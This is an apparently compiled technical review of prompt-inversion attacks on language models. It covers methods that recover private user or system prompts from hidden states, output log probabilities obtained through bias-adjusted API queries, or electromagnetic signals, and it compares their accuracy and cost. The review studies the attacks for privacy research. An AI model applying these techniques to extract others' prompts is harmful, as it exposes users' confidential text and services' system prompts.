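The number of participants seems to matter only because it determines the depth. Accuracy falls with each increase in depth, but only by 5.7 points over 48 layers. Adding participants therefore gives the user little protection, and it helps an attacker who comes second, because that attacker receives shallower states.

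The error rate for names is about twice the rate for tokens overall, partly because one wrong token makes a multi-token name wrong. In one published example, flight "JP650" became "pp250". Most of the errors were in the first sentence, and the rest of the review, more than 100 words, was recovered almost perfectly. Early mistakes evidently don't always prevent later tokens from being recovered. Because the attack picks the closest candidate instead of requiring a match within a threshold, it can still choose the correct token when the preceding text is slightly wrong. The start of a prompt may be harder to recover because Llama-7B has little context there for predicting the next token.

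### When the attacker has slightly different weights

Gradient fitting requires a model that reproduces the victim's states, which the base model may not do if the victim has been fine-tuned. For models personalised with LoRA, Qu and colleagues alternate between fitting the text and estimating the unknown LoRA weights. This method recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-65B, three percentage points below the result for Llama-65B itself.

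Dong and colleagues had much less success when they used Llama-3-8B as a stand-in for two models derived from it. Even after they trained the stand-in to imitate the victim's states, the best F1 on mental health prompts was 43 for a medical version and 31 for Llama-3.1, compared with more than 90 when the attacker had the right weights. The comparison with Qu and colleagues is loose, because the models, weight changes and attacks all differ. But checking candidates probably helps here too, since the correct token can still produce the closest state even when no token matches exactly.

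For an attacker without suitable weights, Dong and colleagues train a T5 translation model to turn hidden states into text. The model, trained on about 9,500 general prompts, reached an F1 of 89 on the mental health prompts at depth 16 of Llama-3-8B. It failed on coding prompts, which contained tokens that the training text lacked. Like the token classifiers, it needs examples similar to the victim's text, whereas gradient descent with the right weights does not.

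### A simpler attack on five layers

Fan and colleagues argue that recovery does not require such elaborate methods. Their attack, ActInv, starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and adjusts all positions together for 2,000 steps, using cosine distance with no added term. It then takes the nearest token at each position without checking other candidates.

ActInv was tested on the states after five layers of ten models, using the general questions of AlpacaEval and a set of medical dialogues. Without defences, token precision was at least 99.7% and recall at least 98.4% on all six Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Results for the Falcon3 family improved with size. On AlpacaEval, precision was 95.7% and recall 92.3% for the 1-billion-parameter model, and both were above 99% for the 10-billion-parameter model.

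ActInv scores higher than ER, although the two methods are very similar. They differ in starting point, distance measure, learning rate and victim models. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, since Dong and colleagues also found a Qwen model easier to attack than Llama-3.

These results also may not extend to deeper layers, since a simple fit may be enough after five layers but fail after 60. At depth 60 of Llama-65B, an ordinary fit combined with a nearest-token lookup, essentially ActInv's method, recovered only 38.5% of tokens.

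Most of ActInv's improvement came in the first 1,000 steps, and the second 1,000 added little. Fan and colleagues measured this with half the values in each state set to zero, so a fit to intact states may converge sooner.

The token classifier scored 43 in their comparison on Qwen3-8B, which also covered four other attacks. The scores are means of token precision and recall.

| Attack | Prompts | Score | Time per prompt |
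|---|---|---|---|
| Token classifier | Full | 43.1 | 0.22 min, excluding training |
| TBS | Full | 88.3 | 7.43 min |
| Attack by Qu and colleagues | Full | 98.5 | 9.59 min |
| ActInv | Full | 99.5 | 7.20 min |
| SipIt | Cut to a tenth | 99.7 | 4.92 min |
| ActInv | Cut to a tenth | 99.7 | 0.78 min |

SipIt was so slow that Fan and colleagues cut each prompt to a tenth of its length for that comparison, leaving fewer than four tokens on average. ActInv was about six times faster on these fragments. Fan and colleagues expect its advantage to grow with prompt length, reasoning that SipIt's computation grows with the cube of the length and ActInv's with the square. But this assumes that SipIt reprocesses all the preceding text at each step. If the attacker caches the keys and values of the tokens already recovered, SipIt's computation also grows with the square, so the results from these fragments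 may not carry over to full prompts.

The comparison may also be unfair to TBS, because some of its errors may come from stopping early. TBS took almost the same time as ActInv, which suggests that it ran for a similar number of steps, far fewer than its original limit of 50,000.

Fan and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt takes 20 to 40 seconds, which appears to be too low. They measured about 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps, so 100 tokens would take 200 seconds at 1,000 steps and 400 seconds at 2,000. Those figures are closer to the times in the table, and still short enough for an attacker who doesn't need the prompt immediately.

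### Testing more candidates after the fit

In a July 2026 study of GPT-2 Small, Słowikowski and Majewski varied both the number of steps and the number of candidates. Their attack uses the final layer and fits one position at a time. After each fit, the attacker tests the C candidate tokens nearest to the fitted vector in order and accepts the first one that reproduces the observed state closely enough, or the nearest token if none does. All prompts had at most ten tokens.

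| Setting | Step budget | Candidates (C) | Exact match on web text | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 s |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 s |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 s |

The researchers attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider candidate window, but the step budget also doubled. In a separate test on 50 prompts, they kept C at 2,000 and varied only the number of steps. Exact match rose from about 14% with 250 steps to 84% with 2,000 steps. If this result carries over, the extra steps and the extra candidates each account for roughly half the rise. The split is uncertain because a score of 84% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about five points.

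Extra candidates help recover tokens that the fit doesn't rank near the top. When the attack recovered a token correctly, that token was usually at or near the top of the list within 300 steps. In the other cases, the correct token typically never got there, even after 2,000 steps. A window of 10,000 candidates covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so at this setting the attack relies partly on brute force.

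Some errors may instead occur because the attack accepts a wrong token before it tests the correct one. The study reports that even where the attack first went wrong, the correct token was rarely far from the top of the list. If it was among the first 2,000, an earlier candidate must have passed the test, as happens in the candidate search when the threshold is too loose. Choosing the best match in the window would prevent this error without extra steps.

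Most of the failures were on common function words, mainly "the", "and" and "of", and on the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a small error in the fit can select a neighbouring token. They conclude that names, numbers and technical terms are easier to recover, which would be bad for privacy because these are often the sensitive parts of a prompt.

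The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Common words would top a list of errors even if every token were equally hard to recover, because they occur so often. The study also notes that 417 of the 542 wrong tokens begin with a space, but so do most tokens in ordinary English text under GPT-2's tokenizer. The prompts with errors, about 150 in all, had between three and four wrong tokens each on average, and many of these probably followed from an earlier mistake. A failure rate for each type of token would show whether some types are harder to recover than others.

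Qu and colleagues added candidates from a language model because they also found prepositions and punctuation hard to recover. A language model predicts these tokens well, so ten of its guesses may be as useful as thousands of candidates chosen by distance alone. But sensitive words are not always easy to recover either, since the attack recovered only about two thirds of names and key terms in the deeper layers.

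### What more steps can and cannot repair

Extra steps help while the fit is still moving towards the right answer. This is why results on GPT-2 improve so much between 250 and 2,000 steps, and why Qu and colleagues saw clear gains when they raised a small budget. They tried up to 5,000 steps and found almost no further benefit once the fit had converged. The number of steps needed ranges from about 1,000 for ActInv at depth 5 to 30,000 for TBS at depth 24.

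Once the fit has settled on a false solution, more steps at the same settings only refine that solution. A different learning rate or a term that favours real embeddings may help, but a new starting point does not reliably help. When Dong and colleagues ran TBS on Llama-3.3-70B, the mismatch for one of four prompts grew, and F1 ended at 73. Starting from random noise instead of fixed values slowed convergence and worsened the results.

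More gradient descent steps can't make up for using a model with the wrong weights, because even an input that reproduced the observed states perfectly would be the wrong one. When two tokens have nearly identical embeddings, testing both against the observed state is more efficient than making the fit precise enough to tell them apart.

Fitting takes more computation than such tests. With the weights fixed, one step takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes for each token. A fit of 2,000 steps takes about 4,000 passes per token, or 40 times the 100 or so guesses that the search guided by a language model needs. A fit of 50,000 steps takes about 1,000 times as many passes as that search. Graphics cards can process all positions in parallel, so the difference in running time is smaller.

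An attacker can save time by testing tokens during the fit, as SipIt does, instead of after it. On 100 ten-token prompts, SipIt was 47 times faster than the high-accuracy setting of Słowikowski and Majewski, which missed four prompts that SipIt recovered.

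## Recovering a prompt from a single state or from output probabilities

An attacker who has only the hidden state at the last position can't confirm a prompt one token at a time, and there are far too many possible prompts to test them all. Most such attacks therefore train a decoder, a model that tries to reconstruct the prompt from that single vector. The decoder usually recovers the topic but gets many of the words wrong.

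The vector has more than enough capacity to encode the text. Specifying 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 272 bits, while a state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors. The difficulty is building a decoder that can recover the text from the vector.

### Feeding the state to a language model

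Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, built their decoder from an existing language model and a small network called an adapter. A language model expects a sequence of token embeddings, so the adapter turns the single state h into k vectors of the right size:

xᵢ = N(W h + gᵢ uᵢ), for i from 1 to k.

Here N is a normalisation step, and W h gives every position a copy of the state, transformed if the two models differ in width. The vector uᵢ is the i-th part of the output of a two-layer network applied to h, and the learned number gᵢ sets how much uᵢ contributes. The language model receives the k vectors and a short written instruction, then generates the text. In the main experiments, only the adapter is trained, not the language model.

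For 16-token prompts, 16 vectors worked best, and 32 did worse. The researchers therefore set k, the number of vectors, to the prompt length and trained a separate adapter for each length. An attacker with only one state can't count the tokens, so they would have to guess the length or train on mixed lengths.

The budget consists of training pairs, each a text and the state it produces. Zhao and colleagues used 640,000 Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens each, or 10.2 million tokens. Each passage yields only one training example, whereas the token classifiers of Luo, Yu and Xiao get one from every token. An attacker without the model's weights has to send every passage through the live system.

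Increasing the number of pairs from 10,000 to 640,000 raised BERTScore, which uses word embeddings to measure similarity in meaning, from 64 to 80 out of 100. The average gain was 2.7 points per doubling, but the last doubling added only 1.6. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because training covered 150,000 passages with the smallest set (15 passes) and 1.92 million with the largest (three passes).

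As a control, the researchers trained a decoder on states paired with unrelated texts. It reached a BERTScore of 40 and a token F1 of 9, compared with 78 and 48 for correct pairs. The decoder therefore uses information from the state, but it can reach a BERTScore of about 40 just by writing plausible Wikipedia text.

### Recovery by layer in Rep2Text

Zhao and colleagues trained separate adapters for six of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 16-token Wikipedia passages. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words regardless of order, much like token F1. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well each reconstruction preserved the sentence structure, the named entities and the topic. All scores are out of 100.

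| Depth | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 44 | 76 | 62 | 69 | 88 |
| 10 | 48 | 47 | 78 | 66 | 74 | 91 |
| 15 | 48 | 45 | 77 | 62 | 75 | 91 |
| 20 | 44 | 42 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 91 |
| 25 | 42 | 39 | 72 | 54 | 71 | 89 |
| 30 | 40 | 37 | 71 | 53 | 69 | 88 |

Recovery is strongest around depths 10 to 15, but the peak depends on the measure. Word order and sentence structure are recovered best at depth 10 and entities at depth 15, while the topic score is the same from depth 10 to depth 20. Differences between neighbouring depths are small. ROUGE-1 has a standard deviation of about 23 points across passages, so an average over 1,000 passages has a standard error of about 0.7. The 8-point fall from depth 10 to depth 30 is far too large to be chance, but the 2-point rise from depth 5 to depth 10 is less certain.

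With the same decoder, ROUGE-1 peaked at other depths for other models. Mistral-7B scored highest at depth 15, with 55. Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 45 or 46 from depth 4 to depth 13, then fell to 38. Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, rose from 45 at depth 4 to 64 at depth 26. Gemma's best layer had the highest ROUGE-1 of all four models but the lowest entity and topic scores, so greater word overlap did not mean that the decoder recovered more of the important content.

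One reconstruction had a token F1 of 77 even though it got facts wrong. The original text was the opening of a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for best foreign language film. The decoder wrote about the 80th awards and changed the number of films from 18 to 14.

Longer prompts are much harder to recover. The table's first four rows are for Llama-3.1-8B and the last two are for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored about 2 points lower at 16 tokens. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words.

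| Prompt length | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 62 | 42 | 93 |
| 16 tokens | 48 | 28 | 91 |
| 32 tokens | 40 | 18 | 86 |
| 64 tokens | 36 | 13 | 82 |
| 128 tokens | 30 | 8 | 72 |
| 256 tokens | 30 | 7 | 68 |

ROUGE-1 stops falling at 128 tokens, but the score of 30 probably overstates how many of the informative words the decoder recovers, because any two long English passages share many instances of "the", "of" and "and". The ROUGE-2 score of 7 suggests that almost none of the original phrasing survives.

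### Gist and detail in Faithful Activation Verbalization

In September 2026, much of the same team reached a different result about depth in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026). They trained decoders on 165,760 texts of up to 64 tokens, drawn from Wikipedia, news, scientific papers, emotional posts and reviews, chatbot requests, and instructions about how a chatbot should behave. Their adapter turns the state into 64 vectors, and they also fine-tune the language model that reads them, using LoRA. In a second stage, the decoder generates eight reconstructions of each training text, and preference training makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely.

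The scores measure whether a reader could answer questions about the text from its reconstruction. They don't count correct tokens, so a reconstruction could earn full marks without matching any phrase in the original. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads only the reconstruction and answers one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail. It then compares each answer with the original text and grades it from 0 to 4. For a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, the gist question is what the text says overall, and the detail question is which number the ceremony was.

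The researchers tested six layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six of Mistral-Small-24B, from near the bottom of each model to the last layer. Both scores were low for early layers and generally improved with depth. The table shows the scores at the best layer for each combination, as percentages of the maximum. Layers are numbered from zero, so the last layer is 31 in Llama and 39 in Mistral.

| States from | Decoder | Best layer | Gist and detail before preference training | Gist and detail after |
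|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 42 and 50 | 59 and 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 31 | 35 and 43 | 63 and 62 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 39 | 44 and 51 | 57 and 60 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 34 | 36 and 46 | 64 and 64 |

Recovery improved most clearly with depth for news and scientific text. Emotional text reached a high score by the middle layers and then levelled off, and recovery of chatbot requests depended little on the deepest layers. Wikipedia was among the hardest sources at every depth, and its detail score improved little in the later layers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder, that score fell at the last layer after preference training. About 13% of the outputs at that layer had become repetitive, which accounted for roughly 70% of the fall, so most of the fall comes from the decoder rather than the states.

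The layer-by-layer tests in *Rep2Text* used only Wikipedia passages and did not include the texts that gained most from depth in the later study, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. They also use different measures, and later layers may hold meaning in a form a decoder can use more easily even as exact wording becomes harder to extract. Scoring the same reconstructions at each layer with both ROUGE and the two questions would show how much of the difference comes from the measure.

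Preference training improves gist and detail scores far more than exact recovery. In a test on Qwen3-4B, one round raised gist from 25 to 33 and detail from 34 to 40, while the F1 score for names and numbers stayed at 23. Qwen3-32B assigned the gist and detail scores and also supplied the training rewards, so the decoder may partly have learned to write what this judge scores highly. But the decoder also improved under another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, whose ratings of how well it conveyed the intent of harmful requests rose from 64 to 77.

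Personal details in clinical summaries were much harder to recover. After preference training, answers based on the reconstruction gave the patient's correct name in 3% of cases. They gave the correct sex in 70%, down from 96% before the training and no better than guessing without any reconstruction. They gave the age to within two years in 27%, down from 49%.

### A prompt decoder trained on 2.5 million pairs

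The attacker in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* estimates a hidden state from electromagnetic signals instead of receiving it directly. A probe next to the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5 records the signals while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct computes its token scores, and a neural network converts the recording into an estimate of the final state, which has 2,048 dimensions. A two-layer adapter then turns this estimate into 48 vectors, and a T5 model generates the prompt from them.

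The researchers generated 2,688,674 pairs of prompts and states for this one model and trained on 2,551,308 of them, four times as many as *Rep2Text* used. The model's weights are public, so they could do this entirely in software. The attacker also needs to record signals from a reference device to learn how signals relate to states. With 250 recordings per word for 50 words, the estimated state never yielded the correct output token. With 500 recordings per word it did so 65% of the time, and with 2,000, 94% of the time.

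Across 1,024 test prompts, the reconstructions had an average semantic similarity of 0.82 to the originals, and 88.7% contained the correct keyword. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by a keyword and nothing else. The decoder had not seen that exact wording in training, but the test was still favourable because the request was the same each time, which accounts for part of the similarity.

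The keyword was also the word the model was about to output, so the state had to encode it. Multiplying the estimated state by the model's public output matrix identified the keyword directly in 94.3% of cases, slightly more often than the prompt decoder did. The 88.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that a final state reveals words from elsewhere in the prompt.

### Output probabilities as a final state

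An attacker may be able to obtain a final state from an ordinary API, if the service reveals enough of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, start from the model's last step, in which each token i gets the score wᵢ · h. Here h is the final state and wᵢ is that token's row in the output matrix. The log probability is this score minus a constant that is the same for every token, so subtracting one log probability from another removes the constant:

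log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h.

If h has D numbers, D + 1 log probabilities give D such equations, which is normally enough to determine h. The researchers use D + 100 randomly chosen tokens because some of the equations can be nearly redundant. An attacker who doesn't know the output matrix gets h multiplied by an unknown fixed matrix, but a trained decoder can work with that version.

Their attack, PILS, collects one such vector for each token the model generates and gives the sequence to a T5 model trained to reconstruct the prompt. The training set had about 2 million instructions. The table shows the exact match rate for Llama 2 Chat on held-out instructions and on two other datasets not used in training.

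| Steps in training | Steps at test time | Instructions | Coding requests | Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract reports a rise from 17% to 60% on coding requests. The 17% is for output2prompt, the best earlier method, which uses only the generated text, so the two attacks differ in their inputs as well as their methods. Comparing PILS results with each other better isolates the effect of the number of steps. With the same trained decoder, using 32 steps instead of 16 at test time raised exact match by 33 points on coding requests, 5 on instructions and 3 on the Anthropic prompts. For Llama 3 Instruct, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 9.5 points.

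### Why further steps reveal further tokens

A final state serves mainly to predict the next token, so parts of the prompt that don't affect that token may be hard to recover from it. They become easier to recover when the reply turns to related content. Nazir and colleagues followed their decoder's guesses step by step and found that some prompt words became recoverable only after several steps. For example, "afraid" became recoverable just after the model output "fear". The link is not always so direct, since "felt" became recoverable when the model output "have".

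Chat models often restate a request before answering it, which may explain the large gain on coding requests. When asked to write a Python script to average the numbers stored in an array, Llama 2 Chat began its reply with "Sure!" and a description of the script. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the 16th token falls just before "an array". An attacker with 16 steps would miss the end of the restatement, while one with 32 would see all of it. Steps beyond the restatement have less to add, and going from 32 to 64 raised the result by only 1 point.

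Models without chat training tend to repeat their prompts word for word. On the base version of Llama 2, the best of several simple requests to reveal the prompt recovered 61.5% of coding prompts exactly, while PILS with 32 steps recovered 48.1%.

The decoder benefits from extra steps only if it was trained on several; the version trained on a single step did not improve when it received more. PILS also depends on the model it was trained for. The 16-step decoder's token F1 on instructions was 84 on the original 7-billion-parameter model but 47 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

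The number of training prompts also matters. Logit2text, an earlier attack that uses the probabilities from one step, recovered 17% of instructions exactly in the comparison by Nazir and colleagues. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) report in *PTP* that it was trained on 2.33 million prompts. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained it on 15,000 prompts from each of eight datasets and got an average exact match of 0.05% on the same model. The test prompts differ, but a gap this large suggests that thousands of examples are far too few for Logit2text. Ye and colleagues' own attack reuses the target model as its decoder, and they report that it matches earlier methods with 80% less data.

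### How many queries the probabilities require

APIs rarely return thousands of log probabilities at once, so the attacker may have to measure them one by one. Nazir and colleagues describe a method for services that report the log probability of the top token and let users add a bias to any token's score. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes a chosen token the top one, halving the range of possible values with each query. Subtracting this bias from the original top token's log probability gives the chosen token's log probability. The number of queries grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the desired precision.

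For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimate that one generation step requires about 4,600 log probabilities, compared with 100,277 for the full vocabulary. If each value could lie in a range of 32 and the attacker wanted a precision of 0.001, finding each one would take about 15 queries. One step would then require 69,000 queries, and 32 steps about 2.2 million. PILS needs fewer queries than reading the full vocabulary once only if it uses 21 steps or fewer, so the settings with the best recovery need more queries than the older attack. These are estimates, because the researchers tested PILS on open models whose probabilities they could read directly.

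All these queries must also run on the same hidden prompt. That is possible for a system prompt, which the service adds to every request, but normally not for a prompt that another user sent once. However, system prompts are harder to recover. With 64 steps, PILS reached a token F1 of only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89 on ordinary instructions.

### Searching for the prompt without a trained decoder

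An attacker who has the model's weights can search, without any training pairs, for a prompt that reproduces the observed outputs. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes SODA, an attack that adapts Song and Raghunathan's softmax method, which adjusts a score for every possible token at each position. SODA regularly checks whether the top-scoring tokens reproduce the outputs, and restarts from random scores if the search gets stuck.

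The researchers varied how much of the model's output SODA was given. They ran SODA for 1,000 steps on random prompts of one to three tokens, using a small model called TinyStories-33M. The table shows the exact match rate. Logits are the token scores before the model converts them to probabilities.

| Visible for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
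| Text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top logit | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 10 logits | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 logits | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Extra output tokens help most when each one carries little information about the prompt. When all the logits are available, one output token is enough to identify these very short prompts, and adding more tokens lowers the success rate slightly, perhaps because the search becomes harder to complete in 1,000 steps.

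Prompt length limits this attack much more than it limits a search that uses the hidden state at every position. With up to 100,000 steps, SODA recovered all random three-token prompts from TinyStories-33M but only 13.6% of ten-token prompts. The number of layers made little difference in the two versions of GPT-2 that Skapars and colleagues tested. For five-token prompts, exact match was 93.7% with 12 layers and 92.2% with 48. For seven-token prompts, it was 29.4% and 32.9%, and for ten-token prompts, it was below 1% in both models.

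## Why deeper states are sometimes easier to read

Recovery sometimes improves with depth, even though each transformer layer computes its states only from the previous layer's states and so cannot add information about the prompt. TBS scored higher at depth 24 of Llama-2-7B than at depth 16. *Rep2Text* did best at depths 10 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and at depth 26 of Gemma-7B. The decoders in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* generally improved up to the last layers.

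These results are consistent with the rule, which limits how much information the complete set of states can contain. Most of these decoders read only one position, and an attack may extract less information than the states contain.

### The limit on a complete set of states

Let P be the prompt and H(ℓ) the states at all positions after ℓ layers. The mutual information I(P; H(ℓ)) is the number of bits by which knowing these states reduces the uncertainty about the prompt. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives

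I(P; H(ℓ + 1)) ≤ I(P; H(ℓ)).

The proof writes the information in both layers together in two ways:

I(P; H(ℓ)) + I(P; H(ℓ + 1) | H(ℓ)) = I(P; H(ℓ + 1)) + I(P; H(ℓ) | H(ℓ + 1)).

The second term on the left is what the deeper states add once the shallower ones are known. It is zero because the shallower states determine the deeper ones. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

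The two sides are equal if the deeper states still identify the prompt. According to a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, these states almost surely do in exact arithmetic. If a user picks one of 1,024 equally likely prompts, the complete set of states at each depth then contains 10 bits of information about that choice.

An attacker who holds the complete states at depth 16 of Llama-2-7B can compute the states at depth 24 and attack those instead, but only with the weights of the eight layers in between. The lower TBS score that Dong and colleagues measured at depth 16 therefore can't result from missing information.

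### Why a single position can gain information

Attention lets a layer use the states of all earlier positions when it computes the state at position i:

hᵢ(ℓ + 1) = f(h₁(ℓ), …, hᵢ(ℓ)).

The data-processing inequality still applies, but the limit is now the information in all i earlier states together, so the new state at position i can contain more information than the old state at the same position.

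Suppose a prompt has two tokens. The first is "buy" or "sell", the second is "gold" or "silver", and all four combinations are equally likely. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "buy", (−1, 0) for "sell", (0, 1) for "gold" and (0, −1) for "silver". A simplified attention step averages the embeddings of both positions and adds the result to the last state.

| Prompt | Last state before attention | Last state after attention |
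|---|---|---|
| buy gold | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| sell gold | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| buy silver | (0, −1) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| sell silver | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

Before attention, "buy gold" and "sell gold" have the same last state, which contains one bit about the second token and no information about the first. After attention, all four prompts have different last states, so the last state contains two bits. The states at both positions together already contained two bits before attention, because the first state held the bit about the first token. The layer therefore helps an attacker who reads only the last position, but not one who reads both.

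In a real model, this effect should be largest in the first layer. Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions and found no identical last states, even at the first layer. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves that at each layer either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every pair different states. In exact arithmetic, one layer may therefore be enough for the last state to identify the whole prompt.

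Later layers can still make the traces of earlier tokens stronger. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the state. The changes became much smaller around the middle of the network, especially those from attention. Skipping a layer in the second half also had little effect on the computation at later tokens. In examples with the 8B model, the input tokens affected the answer mainly through the first half of the layers.

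This fits the *Rep2Text* results for Llama-3.1-8B. On this account, the last state gathers context until about the middle of the 32 layers and then specialises in predicting the next token. The match is only suggestive, because Csordás and colleagues worked mostly with mathematics problems, often just ten, while *Rep2Text* used Wikipedia. This account also doesn't explain why recovery from Gemma-7B kept improving until depth 26 of 28.

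### Information that a given decoder can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this observer with one who can choose only from a certain family of decoders, called G here. For a state X and a token Y, the uncertainty that remains is

H_G(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ g(Y | X) that any decoder g in G achieves,

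where g(Y | X) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the state makes possible:

I_G(X → Y) = H_G(Y) − H_G(Y | X).

The first term is the uncertainty for the best decoder in G that doesn't receive the state. With eight equally likely words, it is 3 bits. If the best decoder that receives the state always gives the correct word a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the usable information is 2 bits. If G contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

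Computation can increase usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plaintext, so the encrypted message contains the same information as the plaintext. But an ordinary language-processing model can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted.

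A layer can make a token easier for a linear decoder to read. Suppose a state has two coordinates, a and b, each randomly 1 or −1, and the token is "yes" if they are equal and "no" if they differ. The state has zero usable information about the token for linear decoders. If the next layer adds a third coordinate equal to a × b, a linear decoder can read the token from its sign, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a state contains a lot of information in a nonlinear form that linear predictors can't use.

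The same layers can also make a state easier for one decoder to read and harder for another. In Phi-3.5, the classifier attack with few probes recovered fewer tokens as depth increased, while the model's output layer predicted the next token more accurately.

An attacker must also train a good decoder on a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from data. For typical decoder families, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is looser for more flexible families. Going from 10,000 to 640,000 training pairs, as *Rep2Text* did, would tighten it eightfold. A low score at one depth may therefore mean that the decoder needed more examples there.

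The theory of usable information allows for token recovery to improve with depth, but it does not identify the cause. There are at least three possible causes: the states may move farther apart, the optimiser may work better at some layers, or later states may suit decoders built from language models.

### States that move apart with depth

Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distance between the two closest last states in their sample at three depths.

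| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between hidden states grows about 620-fold with depth. If the error in the observed states stayed the same size, deep states would be much easier to tell apart.

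But the states also get longer. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) reports that the average norm, or length, of the last state in Llama-3.1-8B grows 136-fold, from 0.7 at the first layer to 93.1 at the last. Relative to the norm, the smallest distance rises roughly fivefold, from about 0.14% to 0.67%.

This correction is rough. The two studies used different prompts, and the value of 0.001 has only one significant digit, so the corrected growth could be anywhere from threefold to ninefold. Nikolaou and colleagues also report two figures for the last layer of the unquantised Llama model, 0.620 and 1.274, so the distance between the closest pair evidently depends on the details of the measurement.

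Norms grow because each layer adds its output to the existing state instead of replacing it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers each added an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared norm would be L. After 32 layers the norm would be only about 5.7. A later layer must produce a longer output to have much effect on an already long state, and this makes the state longer still.

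Growth varies widely between models. Gupta and Shenk measured 90-fold to 192-fold growth in four Qwen3 models, but only 7-fold in Pythia-12B and 5-fold in Gemma2-2B. Growth also depends on which layers a study covers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports 4.4-fold growth for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, while Gupta and Shenk measured 139-fold growth for Qwen3-8B over their full range of layers.

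The average norm also depends on which positions are included. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) finds that the state at the first position has a norm about 14 times that of typical later states at the same layer in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In a ten-token prompt, that state would more than double the average norm. Gupta and Shenk avoid this problem by measuring only the last position.

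Longer states are not necessarily easier to read. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that in most current language models, each layer normalises its input, so the next computation depends far more on a state's direction than on its length. A trained decoder can also adjust to the length. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares probes that predict which words in a sentence are grammatically linked. The best score was 0.7755 with the original states and 0.7741 with normalised ones, and the scores differed noticeably only at the deepest layers.

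Von Strauss tested the effect of norm growth on Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts, he computed the distance from each prompt's last state to its nearest neighbour. For each layer, he then divided the 1st percentile of these distances by the average norm. The uncorrected distance grew with depth, but the corrected one stayed roughly stable. This is compatible with the fivefold growth above, because the single closest pair can behave differently from the closest 1% of prompts.

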